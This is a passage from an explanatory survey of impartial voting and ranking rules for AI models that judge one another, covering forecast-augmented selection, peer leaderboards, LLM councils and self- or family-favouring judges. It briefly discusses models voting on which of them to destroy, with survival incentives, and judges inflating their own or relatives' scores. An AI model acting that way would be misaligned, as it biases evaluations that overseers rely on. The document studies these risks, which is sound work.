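Both results require independent votes. Caragiannis and colleagues give an example in which a candidate receives either all of a bloc's votes or none, and the gap grows in proportion to the size of the group. AI judges often have the same preferences and make the same mistakes, so their votes are unlikely to be independent. The second rule also loses its advantage when every candidate has a copy that receives the same votes, because no candidate can beat its own copy, so the default always wins.

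Knowing the voting probabilities doesn't improve the best possible approximation ratio, which stays at 1/2. If two participants each vote for the other with a small probability *p*, the highest vote count averages 2*p* − *p*². The winner's count under any impartial rule averages at most *p*, because the organizer can't tell which of the two will get a vote.

Caragiannis and colleagues acknowledge that they treat the prior information as reliable, which it often won't be in practice.

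### Consistency and robustness

Cembrano and colleagues dropped that assumption in *Impartial Selection with Predictions*, which they presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. Their rules receive a forecast of who will get the most votes, with no indication of whether to believe it. Each rule has two approximation ratios:

- Its consistency is the share of the highest vote count that it secures when the forecast is right.
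- Its robustness is the share that it secures whatever the forecast is.

Always naming the forecast participant has consistency 1 and robustness 0. The permutation rule, which ignores the forecast, has 1/2 for both.

One of the paper's motivations is AI alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), especially the proposal mentioned at the start, in which AI systems vote on which of them people should destroy. Cembrano and colleagues suggest that the forecast could come from a language model that doesn't take part in the vote. That model wouldn't have its own survival to protect because it isn't a candidate for destruction.

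### Moving the forecast winner back in the order

Under the permutation rule, the leader can lose if it comes before most of its supporters in the random order. A rule that uses a forecast can avoid this by placing the likely leader near the end.

In the modified rule, every participant except the forecast winner draws a random number between 0 and 1. The forecast winner gets a fixed number ρ between 1/2 and 1, which the developer chooses. The rule sorts the participants by their numbers, from lowest to highest, and then proceeds as before. It remains impartial because the permutation rule is impartial for every order, and the votes don't affect the order.

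The guarantees hold because the permutation rule's winner always has at least as many votes as any participant receives from those earlier in the order.

First suppose the forecast is right, so the participant it names has the highest vote count, Δ. Each supporter's random number is below ρ with probability ρ, so on average ρΔ supporters come before that participant. The winner therefore has at least ρΔ votes on average, which makes the rule ρ-consistent.

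Now suppose that the forecast is wrong and someone else leads with Δ votes. An ordinary supporter comes before the leader half of the time. If the forecast participant also supports the leader, it comes earlier only when the leader's number is above ρ, which has probability 1 − ρ. In that case the average number of supporters who come earlier is

(Δ − 1)/2 + (1 − ρ) = Δ/2 − (ρ − 1/2).

This is at least (1 − ρ)Δ for every Δ of 1 or more, so the rule is (1 − ρ)-robust. The table also gives the guarantee for a leader with ten votes.

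| ρ | Consistency | Robustness | Guaranteed share when the forecast is wrong and the leader has ten votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.475 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.45 |

At ρ = 0.5, the guarantees are no better than without a forecast. At ρ = 1, the forecast participant always comes last. The robustness is then 0, but the formula shows that a wrong forecast lowers the guaranteed average by at most half a vote. The robustness is 0 only because of contests in which the leader has a single vote, cast by the forecast participant.

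### Nearly right forecasts

*Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026), a survey of algorithms that use forecasts, calls for every result of this kind to specify what the forecast predicts, what the algorithm tries to achieve, how to measure the forecast's error and which incentive property holds. Three of these are clear for the modified permutation rule: the forecast predicts who gets the most votes, the aim is a winner with many votes, and the incentive property is impartiality. The treatment of error is cruder, because consistency applies only if the participant named in the forecast leads or ties for the lead.

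The proof also shows that the winner averages at least ρ times the forecast participant's vote count, even if that participant isn't the leader. With ρ = 1, forecasting a model with nine votes when the leader has ten still guarantees a winner with at least nine.

### Why one winner allows no better trade-off

For any impartial rule that picks a single winner, consistency and robustness add up to at most 1. The proof again uses two participants, *a* and *b*, in a group where nobody else votes, and a forecast that names *a*.

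If the only vote is *b*'s vote for *a*, the forecast is right, so *a* must win with probability at least equal to the consistency. If the only vote is *a*'s vote for *b*, the forecast is wrong, so *b* must win with probability at least equal to the robustness. If both vote, *a* and *b* keep these probabilities because the rule is impartial. The two probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so neither can the consistency and robustness. The modified rule reaches this limit for every ρ from 1/2 to 1.

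### Comparison with a plain lottery

A simpler rule can match these guarantees. With some probability it selects the forecast participant outright, and otherwise it runs the ordinary permutation rule. Cembrano and colleagues give this probability as ρ, but it has to be 2ρ − 1 for the two guarantees to be ρ and 1 − ρ. For example, to match ρ = 0.75, the rule selects the forecast participant outright half of the time.

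The two rules can behave very differently in the same contest. In the earlier four-model example, A, C and D vote for B, and B votes for C. Without a forecast, the winner under the permutation rule averages 2.5 votes. The next table shows the winner's average with a forecast, for ρ = 0.75 and the matching lottery.

| Forecast | Modified permutation rule | Plain lottery |
|---|---|---|
| B (right) | 2.97 | 2.75 |
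| C (wrong) | 2.34 | 1.75 |
| A or D (wrong) | 2.34 | 1.25 |

The modified rule does better in every row. If the forecast names A, which has no votes, the lottery selects A half the time, but the modified rule never does. In the alignment proposal, the lottery would often condemn a system that no other system had voted against.

Cembrano and colleagues make a similar argument about unanimous favorites. Suppose 11 of 12 models cast their only vote for the twelfth, but the forecast names one of the 11. With ρ = 0.75, the favorite loses about one contest in 11 under the modified rule, compared with more than half under the lottery. As the group grows, the favorite's chance of losing approaches zero under the modified rule but never falls below one half under the lottery.

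### One vote per participant

A forecast costs less when each participant votes for exactly one other. With ρ = 1, the modified rule then has full consistency and a robustness of 1/2. For an even number of votes Δ, the robustness is

(3Δ − 2)/(4Δ),

which comes to 0.5 for a leader with two votes, 0.63 for one with four and 0.70 for one with ten. Without a forecast, the corresponding guarantees were 0.67, 0.70 and 0.73, so a bad forecast matters little once the leader has many votes.

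The hardest case to analyze is when the participant named in the forecast votes for the true leader. That participant comes last, so its vote never counts toward the leader's tally. But each participant has only one vote, so the leader loses at most one vote.

A developer who wants more protection against a wrong forecast can use the modified rule with probability *q* and the ordinary permutation rule otherwise. This gives a consistency of 2/3 + *q*/3 and a robustness of 2/3 − *q*/6, so raising *q* adds twice as much to consistency as it takes from robustness. By these guarantees alone, the forecast is worth using if it is right more than a third of the time, or more than half the time when participants can vote for any number of others.

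Cembrano and colleagues also proved that consistency and robustness can't add up to more than 3/2 in this setting. A fully consistent rule can therefore have a robustness of at most 1/2, which the modified rule achieves.

### Two or more winners

When a rule selects up to two winners, a forecast can help without weakening the guarantee or requiring a lottery. Cembrano and colleagues use the earlier two-way rule, which runs the permutation rule in both directions, and put the two forecast participants at opposite ends of the order. Each of them then comes last in one of the runs, after all its supporters. The winners have as many votes as the top two if the forecast is right, and at least half as many if it is wrong. Half is also the most that any rule without a lottery can guarantee when it has no forecast.

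With more places, the rule can give all but two to participants named in the forecast and fill the last two with the two-way rule. This keeps full consistency, but the robustness is only 1/*k* for *k* places, because a bad forecast can give most of the places to the wrong participants.

A lottery gives better protection when *k* is large. The paper's rule for this case creates *k* groups, puts one forecast participant in each and distributes everyone else at random. Each group then selects one winner by the modified permutation rule, with all votes from other groups counted from the start. A forecast participant misses an ordinary supporter's vote only if that supporter is in the same group, which has probability 1/*k*, and also comes later in the order, which has probability 1 − ρ. The consistency is therefore

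1 − (1 − ρ)/*k*.

The robustness is

(1 − 2ρ/(*k* + 1)) × (1 − ((*k* − 1)/*k*)^*k*).

The first factor accounts for votes that the rule misses. The second accounts for the chance that several of the true leaders are placed in the same group, where only one can win. Each cell below gives consistency, then robustness.

| Places | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.75 | ρ = 1 | Robustness of a similar rule without a forecast |
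|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75, 0.50 | 0.88, 0.38 | 1, 0.25 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.83, 0.53 | 0.92, 0.44 | 1, 0.35 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.88, 0.55 | 0.94, 0.48 | 1, 0.41 | 0.61 |

For two places, the two-way rule is at least as good on both measures as any version in the table. For three, the group rule with ρ = 1 is only slightly more robust than the rule without a lottery, at 0.35 against 0.33, but its advantage grows as the number of places increases. With 30 places, it is fully consistent and has a robustness of 0.60, compared with 0.63 for the similar rule that doesn't use a forecast.

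Nobody knows how much better a rule could do. For three places, a fully consistent rule can't have a robustness above 2/3, which is almost twice the best figure so far.

### Where the forecast comes from

These rules are impartial only if the forecast doesn't depend on the votes. Suppose that *a* and *b* vote for each other, nobody else votes, and the forecaster sees the votes before naming the leader. If the forecaster breaks the tie in favor of *a*, *a* comes last in the order and wins. But if *b* withdraws its vote, only *b* has received a vote, so the forecaster names *b*, and *b* wins. The developer should therefore record the forecast before collecting any votes.

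A forecast based on the votes from an earlier contest is safe for the current one, but it lets votes in one contest affect the next. A model that marks down a strong rival can keep that rival from being the predicted winner in the next contest, and so improve its own chances there. Developers who train models over many rounds would need a forecast from another source, such as tests with known answers.

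An outside language model can base its forecast on the candidates' answers without violating impartiality. The candidates may then try to influence the forecaster through their answers, and the rule doesn't protect against that.

The forecaster may also be biased toward a candidate from its own model family or one whose style it prefers. This would bring favoritism back into the selection, even though no participant can help itself by voting. The modified permutation rule limits the damage when one candidate is far ahead. In the four-model contest with ρ = 1, a forecaster that wrongly names C raises C's chance from 25% to only 33%. But a biased forecaster has the most power in close contests. When *a* and *b* vote for each other and nobody else votes, the one that the forecaster names is certain to win.

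A more basic objection is that a developer with a good outside judge could let it choose the winner, which would also be impartial and wouldn't require participants to vote. Combining the judge's forecast with the group's votes makes sense when the developer doesn't know which is more reliable, or wants the votes to limit the effect of the judge's mistakes.

A forecast counts as right only if it matches the group's votes, so if the group prefers a confident wrong answer, a forecast that names the correct answer counts as wrong. The forecaster may therefore do best by sharing the group's biases. If a developer asks it for the best answer instead, it will give a different forecast whenever the most popular answer isn't the best one.

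### Tests on language models

Cembrano and colleagues proved their results mathematically and left practical tests to future work. They suggested combining answers from several language models as one application. No practical test of the forecast rules appears to have been published by early December 2026. Margalit and colleagues offer their measurements of bias among 12 models as a baseline for testing impartial rules, but they did not test any.

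The closest work concerns strategic voting under ordinary voting rules. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which a language model receives a preference ranking, everyone else's ballots and one of five voting rules. A program checks every ballot the model could cast to determine whether a dishonest one would have produced a better outcome and whether the model found it. The design has 600 elections and calls for 9,600 responses from four models under four kinds of instructions. The paper reports calculated baselines but no results from the models. The voters are not candidates, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model would vote to help itself win.

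A developer could first test the forecast rules on existing sets of peer votes, without using strategic models. The test would ask an outside model to predict the leader in each set and check whether it is right more than a third of the time, the threshold for contests with one vote each.

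## Ranking every model: peer leaderboards and councils

A leaderboard gives every model a place, not just the winner. A model in seventh place may gain from moving up to sixth, so an impartial ranking has to keep each model from changing its own place. *Ranking Wily People Who Rank Each Other* (Kahng, Kotturi and colleagues, 2018) defines a ranking rule as impartial if, for every participant *i* and place *j*, the probability that *i* ends up in place *j* doesn't depend on the ranking *i* submits. Its examples are people, such as coauthors who decide the order of names on a paper, or job applicants in an online labor market who rank one another for the employer.

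Sorting the models by peer score fails this test, because a model can still move up by lowering a rival's average. Kahng and colleagues make the same point about the rules for dividing a dollar. Under those rules, a partner's report can't change her own share, but it can reduce someone else's and so move her up in a list sorted by share.

A ranking also has a fixed number of places, so if a judge's report moves a rival down, another participant has to move up. Under an impartial rule, that participant can't be the judge. This makes a useful ranking of two models impossible. B's report can't change B's place, so it can't change A's either, because A takes whichever place B doesn't. The same is true of A's report, so the order is the same whatever the two models report.

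### Rankings without a lottery

In *Impartial Rank Aggregation*, Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm (2023) studied rules that don't use a lottery. With three participants, no impartial rule of this kind lets everyone reach every place in the ranking. Such rules exist for four or more participants, and with five or more, an impartial rule can reproduce an order that all participants submit.

However, whatever the size of the group, every impartial rule of this kind can rank B above A even when everyone, including A and B themselves, ranks A above B. Averaging the submitted ranks never does this, and neither does Kemeny-Young, the rule that picks the order with the fewest disagreements, so neither is impartial.

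The rules that Cembrano and colleagues construct also ignore most of what the judges report. One uses only whether each participant ranks one particular rival above itself. Another lets three participants decide the whole ranking. Any two of them determine the third's place, and all three together place everyone else. In a group of 12 models, the other nine would have no influence on the ranking. These rules prove that impartial rankings are possible, but a developer would probably not want to use them for a leaderboard.

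### Two rules that use a lottery

A lottery makes better rules possible, but an impartial ranking still can't always stay close to a standard one. Kahng and colleagues prove this for the Borda count, in which a judge ranking 12 models gives 11 points to the first, 10 to the second and so on down to 0. For every impartial rule, there is a set of 12 rankings for which some model lands at least six places from its Borda place at least half of the time.

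In the proof, the other rankings leave all 12 models almost level, so the ranking submitted by one model, X, settles the order. X comes first under Borda if it submits one ranking and last if it submits a slightly different one. An impartial rule must give X the same chance of each position in both cases, so in at least one of them X lands in the wrong half of the order at least half of the time.

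The example depends on a near tie, where a model's exact place is weak evidence of its quality. Kahng and colleagues therefore also use a more forgiving measure of error, called backward error. For each pair of models, they take the share of judges who rank the first above the second. The backward error is how far these shares would have to change for the standard rule to give a model the place it actually got. An error of 0.1 means changes of up to 10 percentage points would be enough. The changes can differ between models, and Kahng and colleagues leave open whether one set of changes could account for the whole ranking.

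Their first rule, *k*-partite, works as follows when the groups are of equal size:

1. Divide the participants at random into *k* groups.
2. Combine the rankings within each group into one order of all participants, using a standard rule such as Borda.
3. Give each participant a probability of 1/*k* for each place that another group assigned to it. Spread the remaining 1/*k* over places that those groups assigned to their own members.
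4. Draw a complete ranking in which every participant has exactly these chances.

The rule is impartial because a participant's chances depend only on the orders from other groups. A group can't place its own members, so step 3 gives outsiders the places the group had assigned to those members. Step 4 is always possible because each participant's chances add up to 1, and so do the chances for each place. A theorem by Birkhoff and von Neumann guarantees that a lottery over complete rankings can produce any such table of chances.

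The second rule uses a randomly chosen committee. With 12 models and a committee of three, the first member can take only places 1, 4, 7 and 10, the second only 2, 5, 8 and 11, and the third only 3, 6, 9 and 12. Each member gets the reserved place nearest to where the other two members' rankings put it. If those rankings put the first member sixth, it gets seventh place. The nine models outside the committee fill the remaining places in the committee's preferred order. Because no two members share a reserved place, no member's place depends on where another member ends up.

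Both rules come with error bounds that improve as the group grows. If *k* is the cube root of *n*/ln *n*, rounded down, the backward error of the *k*-partite rule is at most 4/*k*, except with a probability of at most 4/*k*. Neither figure is informative until it falls below 1, which takes about 840 participants, and bringing it down to 0.1 takes nearly 900,000. For the committee rule, the developer chooses an error ε and needs a committee of

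*k* = 1 + (2/ε²) × ln(*n*³/ε).

With a probability of at least 1 − ε, every participant then lands within *k* + 1 places of where the standard rule would put it if the shares changed by less than ε. For 12 models and an ε of 0.5, the formula requires a committee of more than 60.

The bounds are therefore useless for a dozen models, but the rules' behavior is easy to calculate when all 12 judges submit the same ranking. The next table also includes the simplest impartial ranking rule, which splits the group into two random halves, has each half rank the other, and takes models alternately from the two lists.

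| Rule | Chance that the best model comes first | Lowest place it can get |
|---|---|---|
| Two halves that rank each other | 50% | 2nd |
| *k*-partite with four groups | 75% | 12th |
| Committee of three | 77% | 4th |

By comparison, the permutation rule for choosing one winner fails to pick a unanimous favorite only once in 12 contests when each model casts one vote. A developer who only needs the best model should therefore use a rule for choosing a winner rather than take the top model from an impartial ranking.

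Kahng and colleagues tested all three rules in simulations with 8 to 40 participants. They scored each output by the number of the judges' pairwise comparisons it matched, divided by the number that the best possible order matches. A random order would score about 0.65 at one moderate noise level. All three rules scored close to 1 in the larger groups, though the *k*-partite results varied most. This measure treats every pair alike, so a mistake about first place barely lowers the score, even though it is the mistake that leaderboard readers are most likely to notice.

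In a perfectly impartial ranking, a model in third place can't use its judgments to change its own place, but it can still affect which two models rank above it. This may matter to the model, just as an applicant who is third on an employer's list is more likely to be considered if the first two are weak. Kahng and colleagues considered a stronger condition that would also prevent this influence, and found evidence that no reasonable rule can meet it.

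### Six systems in which models judge one another

None of the peer leaderboards and councils for AI models uses rules like these. Besides Agents-as-Peers and *LLMs Judge Themselves*, there are at least four such systems. In *Language Model Council* (Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2024), 20 models judged one another's advice on conflicts between people. *AutoBench* (Loi, Muià and colleagues, 2025) repeats a cycle in which one model writes a task and every model answers it and scores all the answers. LLM-PeerReview, introduced in *Scoring, Reasoning, and Selecting the Best!* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2025), chooses one answer to each question instead of ranking models. The fourth, LLM Council, is a weekend project by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI. Its models rank one another's answers before a "chairman" model writes a final one, according to VentureBeat.

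| System | Judges | Do self-scores count? | Does it hide names? | How it combines judgments | What links a judge's report to its own standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents-as-Peers | 12 | No | Yes | Average score | Rivals' averages |
| *LLMs Judge Themselves* | 6 | Tested both ways | Yes | Kemeny-Young, compared with other voting rules | Rivals' ranks, and its own if self-votes count |
| Language Model Council | 20 | Yes | Main text doesn't specify | Ratings from pairwise matches | Its own matches and rivals' ratings |
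| AutoBench | 12 | Yes | Main text doesn't specify | Average weighted by each judge's own results | Its own score, rivals' scores and voting weights |
| LLM-PeerReview | 4 | Yes | Main text doesn't specify | Plain or weighted average | Its own score and rivals' scores |
| LLM Council | 4 | Yes | Yes | Chairman reads the answers and rankings | The rankings that the chairman reads |

In all six, a judge can still affect its own rank. Hiding names doesn't prevent this. A judge may recognize its own style, and even if it can't tell who wrote what, the scores it gives its rivals change where it ranks.

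### Agents-as-Peers

Margalit and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence of what peer scores measure. Each of their 12 models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, wrote 35 of the 420 questions. Peer scores correlated at 0.904 with accuracy on TruthfulQA and at 0.873 with accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

Agreement with a human was lower on questions the models had written themselves. One of the researchers rated answers to a sample of these questions, and the correlation with peer scores was 0.520 across 540 answers. This isn't directly comparable with the 0.904 on TruthfulQA, which compares the averages of 12 models over 264 questions, so errors about single answers largely cancel out. The human comparison takes answers one at a time. Over 90% of the answers the researcher could assess also got at least 7 out of 10, which leaves little variation to correlate.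 The evidence therefore supports using peer scores to compare models more than to pick the best answer to one question. However, the human ratings came from a single person who wasn't independent of the project.

Some places in the ranking depend on how the researchers combine the scores. When Margalit and colleagues adjusted for how strict each judge was, the top five kept their order and no model moved more than two places. When they replaced averages with Elo ratings, a system from chess that updates after each pairwise comparison, the rank correlation with the original order was only 0.755. An impartial rule would also reorder some models, but some of the places it changed would already have been unreliable.

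The models also influence the ranking through the questions they write. On average, a model's peer score was only 0.04 points higher on its own questions than on others', but Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.41 points higher on its own and Grok 4.1 Fast 0.47 points lower. A rule that is impartial only about scores would still let a model affect its own rank by writing questions that suit it or that its rivals answer poorly.

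Margalit and colleagues acknowledge that excluding self-ratings doesn't guarantee impartial selection. They mention rules that divide the models into groups as a possible next step, but they didn't try one.

### Rankings with and without self-votes

In *LLMs Judge Themselves*, six models answered each question, and each model then ranked all six answers, including its own, presented in random order. The paper compares voting rules by how well the combined ranking matched Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' replies. On a set of general questions, Kemeny-Young had the highest average per-question correlation, at 0.367. Copeland, which counts how many rivals a model beats in head-to-head majorities, reached 0.342. The best single judge reached 0.313, higher than Borda at 0.302 and instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the model with the fewest first places, at −0.151. By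 another measure of rank agreement, the Dodgson rule was slightly ahead of Kemeny-Young, at 0.370 compared with 0.362.

To test the effect of self-votes, the paper compares the rank each model gives itself with the average rank its peers give it. On the general questions, Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked itself 3.02 on average, while its peers ranked it 3.93. Kemeny-Young largely removed the effect of this difference, giving Haiku an average place of 3.98 with self-votes and 4.02 without.

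The paper concludes that a consensus rule greatly reduces the influence of self-preference. That holds for most of the six models, but the remaining difference was largest for one of the two leaders. The table gives their average ranks under Kemeny-Young, where lower is better.

| Questions | GPT-4o (November 2024), with self-votes | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with self-votes | GPT-4o, without | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without |
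|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 2.40 | 2.33 | 2.71 | 2.35 |
| Math | 2.25 | 2.37 | 2.51 | 2.33 |
| Chinese | 2.40 | 1.82 | 2.66 | 1.90 |

On the math questions, excluding self-votes moves first place from GPT-4o to Claude, so a bias that seems small on average can still change which model ranks first.

Rankings with self-votes matched human preferences about as well as those without, or slightly better. This doesn't contradict the poor record of self-scores in Agents-as-Peers, because here a model's own ranking is only one of six and the other five can outweigh it. The comparison with human preferences is also indirect, because it uses Chatbot Arena's ranking of the models in each subject rather than human ratings of these answers. The six models are three versions of GPT-4o and three Claude models, so two of the five peer votes for each model come from its own family.

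### Councils and weighted judges

Each of the 20 models in the Language Model Council expanded five short scenarios into detailed dilemmas, and every model then gave advice on all 100. The judges compared each piece of advice with that of a fixed reference model, Qwen1.5-32B. They saw each pair in both orders to offset any preference for the first or second answer. Zhao and colleagues also asked 102 people to judge nine of the models in the same way, and the council's ranking of those nine correlated with the human ranking at 0.92.

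Twelve of the 20 models rated themselves above the council's score for them. The overall ranking stayed similar without the matches in which a model judged its own answer. The reference model also sits on the council, and every match it judges includes its own answer. Qwen1.5-110B unexpectedly beat GPT-4o to first place, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that being compared with the reference model, a smaller model from the same series, may have helped it.

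They also added fake judges that voted at random and found that larger councils were less affected by them. This is evidence that a large council can tolerate incompetent judges, because random votes tend to cancel out. It provides little evidence about judges with a stake in the result, because votes that favor one model don't cancel out.

AutoBench gives models that score well more influence as judges. After each task, it sets a judge's weight to that judge's own average score so far, divided by the sum of all the models' averages. A model that averages 4.4 thus has 10% more weight than one that averages 4.0. A judge that gives a rival a low score lowers the rival's place in the ranking and reduces the rival's influence in later rounds, including its influence on the judge's own score.

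The weighting assumes that models that answer well also judge well, but Zhao and colleagues found only a weak connection between the two in their council. In a test by Loi and colleagues with 12 open models and 40 tasks, the group's ranking correlated at 0.78 with MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, and at 0.63 with GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. With the best model as the only judge, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.59. The group clearly did better than the single judge on MMLU-Pro, but the 0.04 difference on GPQA means little with only 12 models.

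LLM-PeerReview chooses one answer to each question, so the rules for choosing a winner apply to it. Four small models score all four answers, and the answer with the highest average wins. Across four sets of questions, the chosen answers succeeded 67.4% of the time, compared with 62.7% for the best single model. A version that estimates each judge's reliability from its pattern of scores reached 67.8%.

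When Chen and colleagues let only one of the four models score the answers, the success rate ranged from 62.1% to 66.4%, depending on the judge. Llama 3.1 8B was the best judge. A developer could make the system impartial by letting Llama judge and only the other three compete. The results suggest that using a single judge reduces accuracy only slightly, but the system would also lose Llama's answers, which were the best of the four on trivia questions.

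The default members of Karpathy's council are GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4. According to VirtusLab's *llm council*, a review of the program's code, each model ranks all the answers, including its own, with labels in place of the models' names. Instead of calculating a winner, the council has Gemini, one of the four competitors, read all the answers and rankings and write the final answer. Giving that job to a model from outside the council would remove the most obvious conflict of interest. VentureBeat quotes Karpathy as finding the models "surprisingly willing" to prefer another model's answer to their own. They consistently praised GPT-5.1, while Karpathy found it too wordy and preferred Gemini. This is one user's impression, but it illustrates how a council can agree on a preference that its user doesn't share.

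### Why votes between rivals matter

Many leaderboards, including Chatbot Arena and the Language Model Council, turn pairwise votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model. If A has rating *a* and B has rating *b*, the model predicts that A beats B with probability

e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*).

The leaderboard uses the ratings that best fit all the votes at once. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier result that such ratings behave like a Borda count. In effect, the ratings order models by their average chance of being preferred to the others on the list.

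A model's place therefore depends on matches in which it didn't take part. A vote between models B and C changes both their ratings, and either may move past model A. A's own rating can change too, because a win counts for more against an opponent with a high rating. In a public collection of more than 100,000 human votes, Fleisig and colleagues found that votes on matches between other models shifted a model's rank.

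Removing the matches in which a model judges its own answer doesn't make a peer leaderboard impartial. Comparing every model with a fixed reference model, as in the Language Model Council, reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. Each model's rating then depends only on its own matches against the reference, so model A's votes on model B don't affect A's rating. But they still affect B's rating, and so can change which of the two ranks higher.

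### What an impartial leaderboard would require

Agents-as-Peers would be the easiest system to convert, because Margalit and colleagues have released their data. Without collecting new judgments, a researcher could turn each model's scores into a ranking of the other models, apply the committee or *k*-partite rule, and compare the result with the published order. Repeating the draw many times would show how much accuracy the rule typically loses.

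A live leaderboard would need further changes. Its questions would have to come from outside the group, or the organizer would have to ensure that a model's questions affect only the places of models in other groups. The organizer would also have to accept the first draw of the lottery. Averaging many draws into a steadier ranking would again let a model's report affect its own place, for the same reason as when a rule chooses one winner. If the leaderboard printed peer scores beside the impartial places, readers could sort by score and get the old ranking back.

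AutoBench would need to change its weights as well. If the scores model A gives reduce model B's weight, and B helps to rank A, then A's scores affect its own rank even when the two are in different groups. Weights from an earlier test with known answers would avoid this.

A simpler option is to publish grades instead of places. The organizer could announce in advance that every model with a peer score of at least 8 gets the top grade and every model with at least 7 gets the next. Each model's grade then depends only on the scores other models give it, so the system is impartial without a lottery, and every judge can score every rival. The thresholds must not depend on the scores in the contest. If the top grade went to the best quarter of the models, for example, a model could raise its own grade by giving a rival a low score. With fixed thresholds, however, strict judges can leave the top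 grade empty, and models with the same grade stay unranked.

As of early December 2026, no peer leaderboard for AI models appears to have adopted an impartial rule. Kahng and colleagues were building a labor market in which human applicants would rank one another. But the tests in their paper use simulated judges, who make random errors and do not favor their own work.

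## Candidates that are relatives, copies or allies

Under an impartial rule, a model can still use its vote to help its relatives, though not itself. Relatives often compete in the same contest. For example, all six models in *LLMs Judge Themselves* were versions of GPT-4o or Claude. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet systematically gave higher scores to models from their own families. Models from different companies can also belong to the same lineage, which is a set of models that share a base model, learned from one another's output or are successive versions of one model.

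### Judges and the models they taught

Developers often train a small model (the student) on answers written by a larger one (the teacher), then use the teacher as a judge. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether the judge favors its student. They gave 30,000 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, then trained a separate copy of a small model, Mistral 7B, on each set of answers. They compared the students in pairs on two sets of test questions, with the teachers as judges.

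The preference leakage score measures how much better the students do when their own teacher is the judge. Let *w*(*i*, *j*) be the share of comparisons that student *i* wins according to student *j*'s teacher, and let *a*(*i*) be the average of *w*(*i*, *i*) and *w*(*i*, *j*). The score is

½ × [ (*w*(*i*, *i*) − *a*(*i*))/*a*(*i*) + (*w*(*j*, *j*) − *a*(*j*))/*a*(*j*) ].

On one set of questions, GPT-4o's student won 55.1% of comparisons when GPT-4o judged and 36.8% when Gemini judged. GPT-4o's figure is 19.9% above the average of the two, 45.95%. Gemini's student won 63.2% when Gemini judged and 44.9% when GPT-4o judged, so Gemini's figure is 16.9% above the average for that student. The score is the mean of 19.9% and 16.9%, which is 18.4%. When the students are about equally good, the score is close to the difference between the two judges' win rates for a student, which is 18.3 percentage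 points here.

Li and colleagues then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers.

| Who wrote the student's training answers | Arena-Hard questions | AlpacaEval 2.0 questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge itself | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| A student of the judge, on the same prompts | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| A student of the judge, on different prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
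| A model from the judge's series | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| A model from another series of the judge's family | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

All of these figures measure a judge's bias toward other models' answers. The 23.6% is for a model trained directly on the judge's text, and the bias is barely weaker when the model learned from another student of the judge instead. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, the judges in the last row, showed little preference for models trained on text from newer models of their own brand. Training on a judge's text therefore seems to matter more than sharing a brand with it.

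All the figures in the table come from one pair of teachers, GPT-4o and Gemini. In the main experiment, Llama and Gemini scored 16.4%, but GPT-4o and Llama scored −0.1%. With a larger student, Qwen2.5-14B, the two pairs that included Gemini scored 27.9% and 21.9%, and the pair without it scored 1.7%. Because the score combines two judges' preferences, we can't tell from it which judge is biased. When three people compared answers to 100 of the questions, their verdicts indicated that Gemini favored its students most and Llama least. The table may therefore overstate how much a typical judge favors its students.

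The judges favored their students' answers even though they could not reliably recognize them. When asked to identify those answers, they did about as well as random guessing or worse, whereas a simple classifier trained on the answers could tell which of the three students had written one 82.4% of the time. Li and colleagues also had another model rewrite the answers to remove traces of the teacher. Neutralizing the style cut the score for the GPT and Gemini students from 17.5% to 9.0%, and neutralizing the formatting cut it to 9.8%, which fits the view that judges favor familiar text.

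The bias also depends on the training method. Students that learned from a judge's choices between pairs of answers, rather than from answers the judge had written, had a score of only 5.2%. Mixing a teacher's answers with other training data lowered the score roughly in proportion, but Li and colleagues found no threshold below which the bias disappeared.

### Studies that found small family effects

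Two studies from November 2026 found much weaker favoritism. *RE-SEARCH* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) had six models try to rediscover the main idea of a research paper by asking yes-or-no questions. Three judges scored each model's guess from 1 to 10. Relative to the other two judges' scores, each judge's scores were 0.17 to 0.33 points higher for models from its own family than for other models.

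The three judges were also among the six competitors, so these figures mostly reflect preference for a judge's own answers and are weak evidence about relatives. The judges could see the paper's actual idea, which left less room for taste. Li and colleagues likewise found the least leakage on questions with a definite answer, such as math problems.

Gao and colleagues report that leaving out the judge from a competitor's own family changed their results by at most 0.08 points and left the order of the models unchanged. Those results measure how much each model improved after reading a survey that named the idea. This check would miss a constant bias, because a bonus that a judge adds to a relative's score both before and after the reading cancels out. The rankings by individual judges are better evidence about such bias. GPT-5.4 came first with all three judges, and the Qwen judge ranked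 the Qwen model last.

In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) trained models to have different characters and had them score the same stories. The judges favored stories from their own model family only slightly. Being from the same family as a story's author also didn't help a judge recognize the author's character.

The size of the effect therefore depends on the relationship and the task. It is largest when a candidate was trained on text the judge generated and the questions are open-ended, and it can be close to zero for models that merely come from the same company.

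### Judges that make the same mistakes

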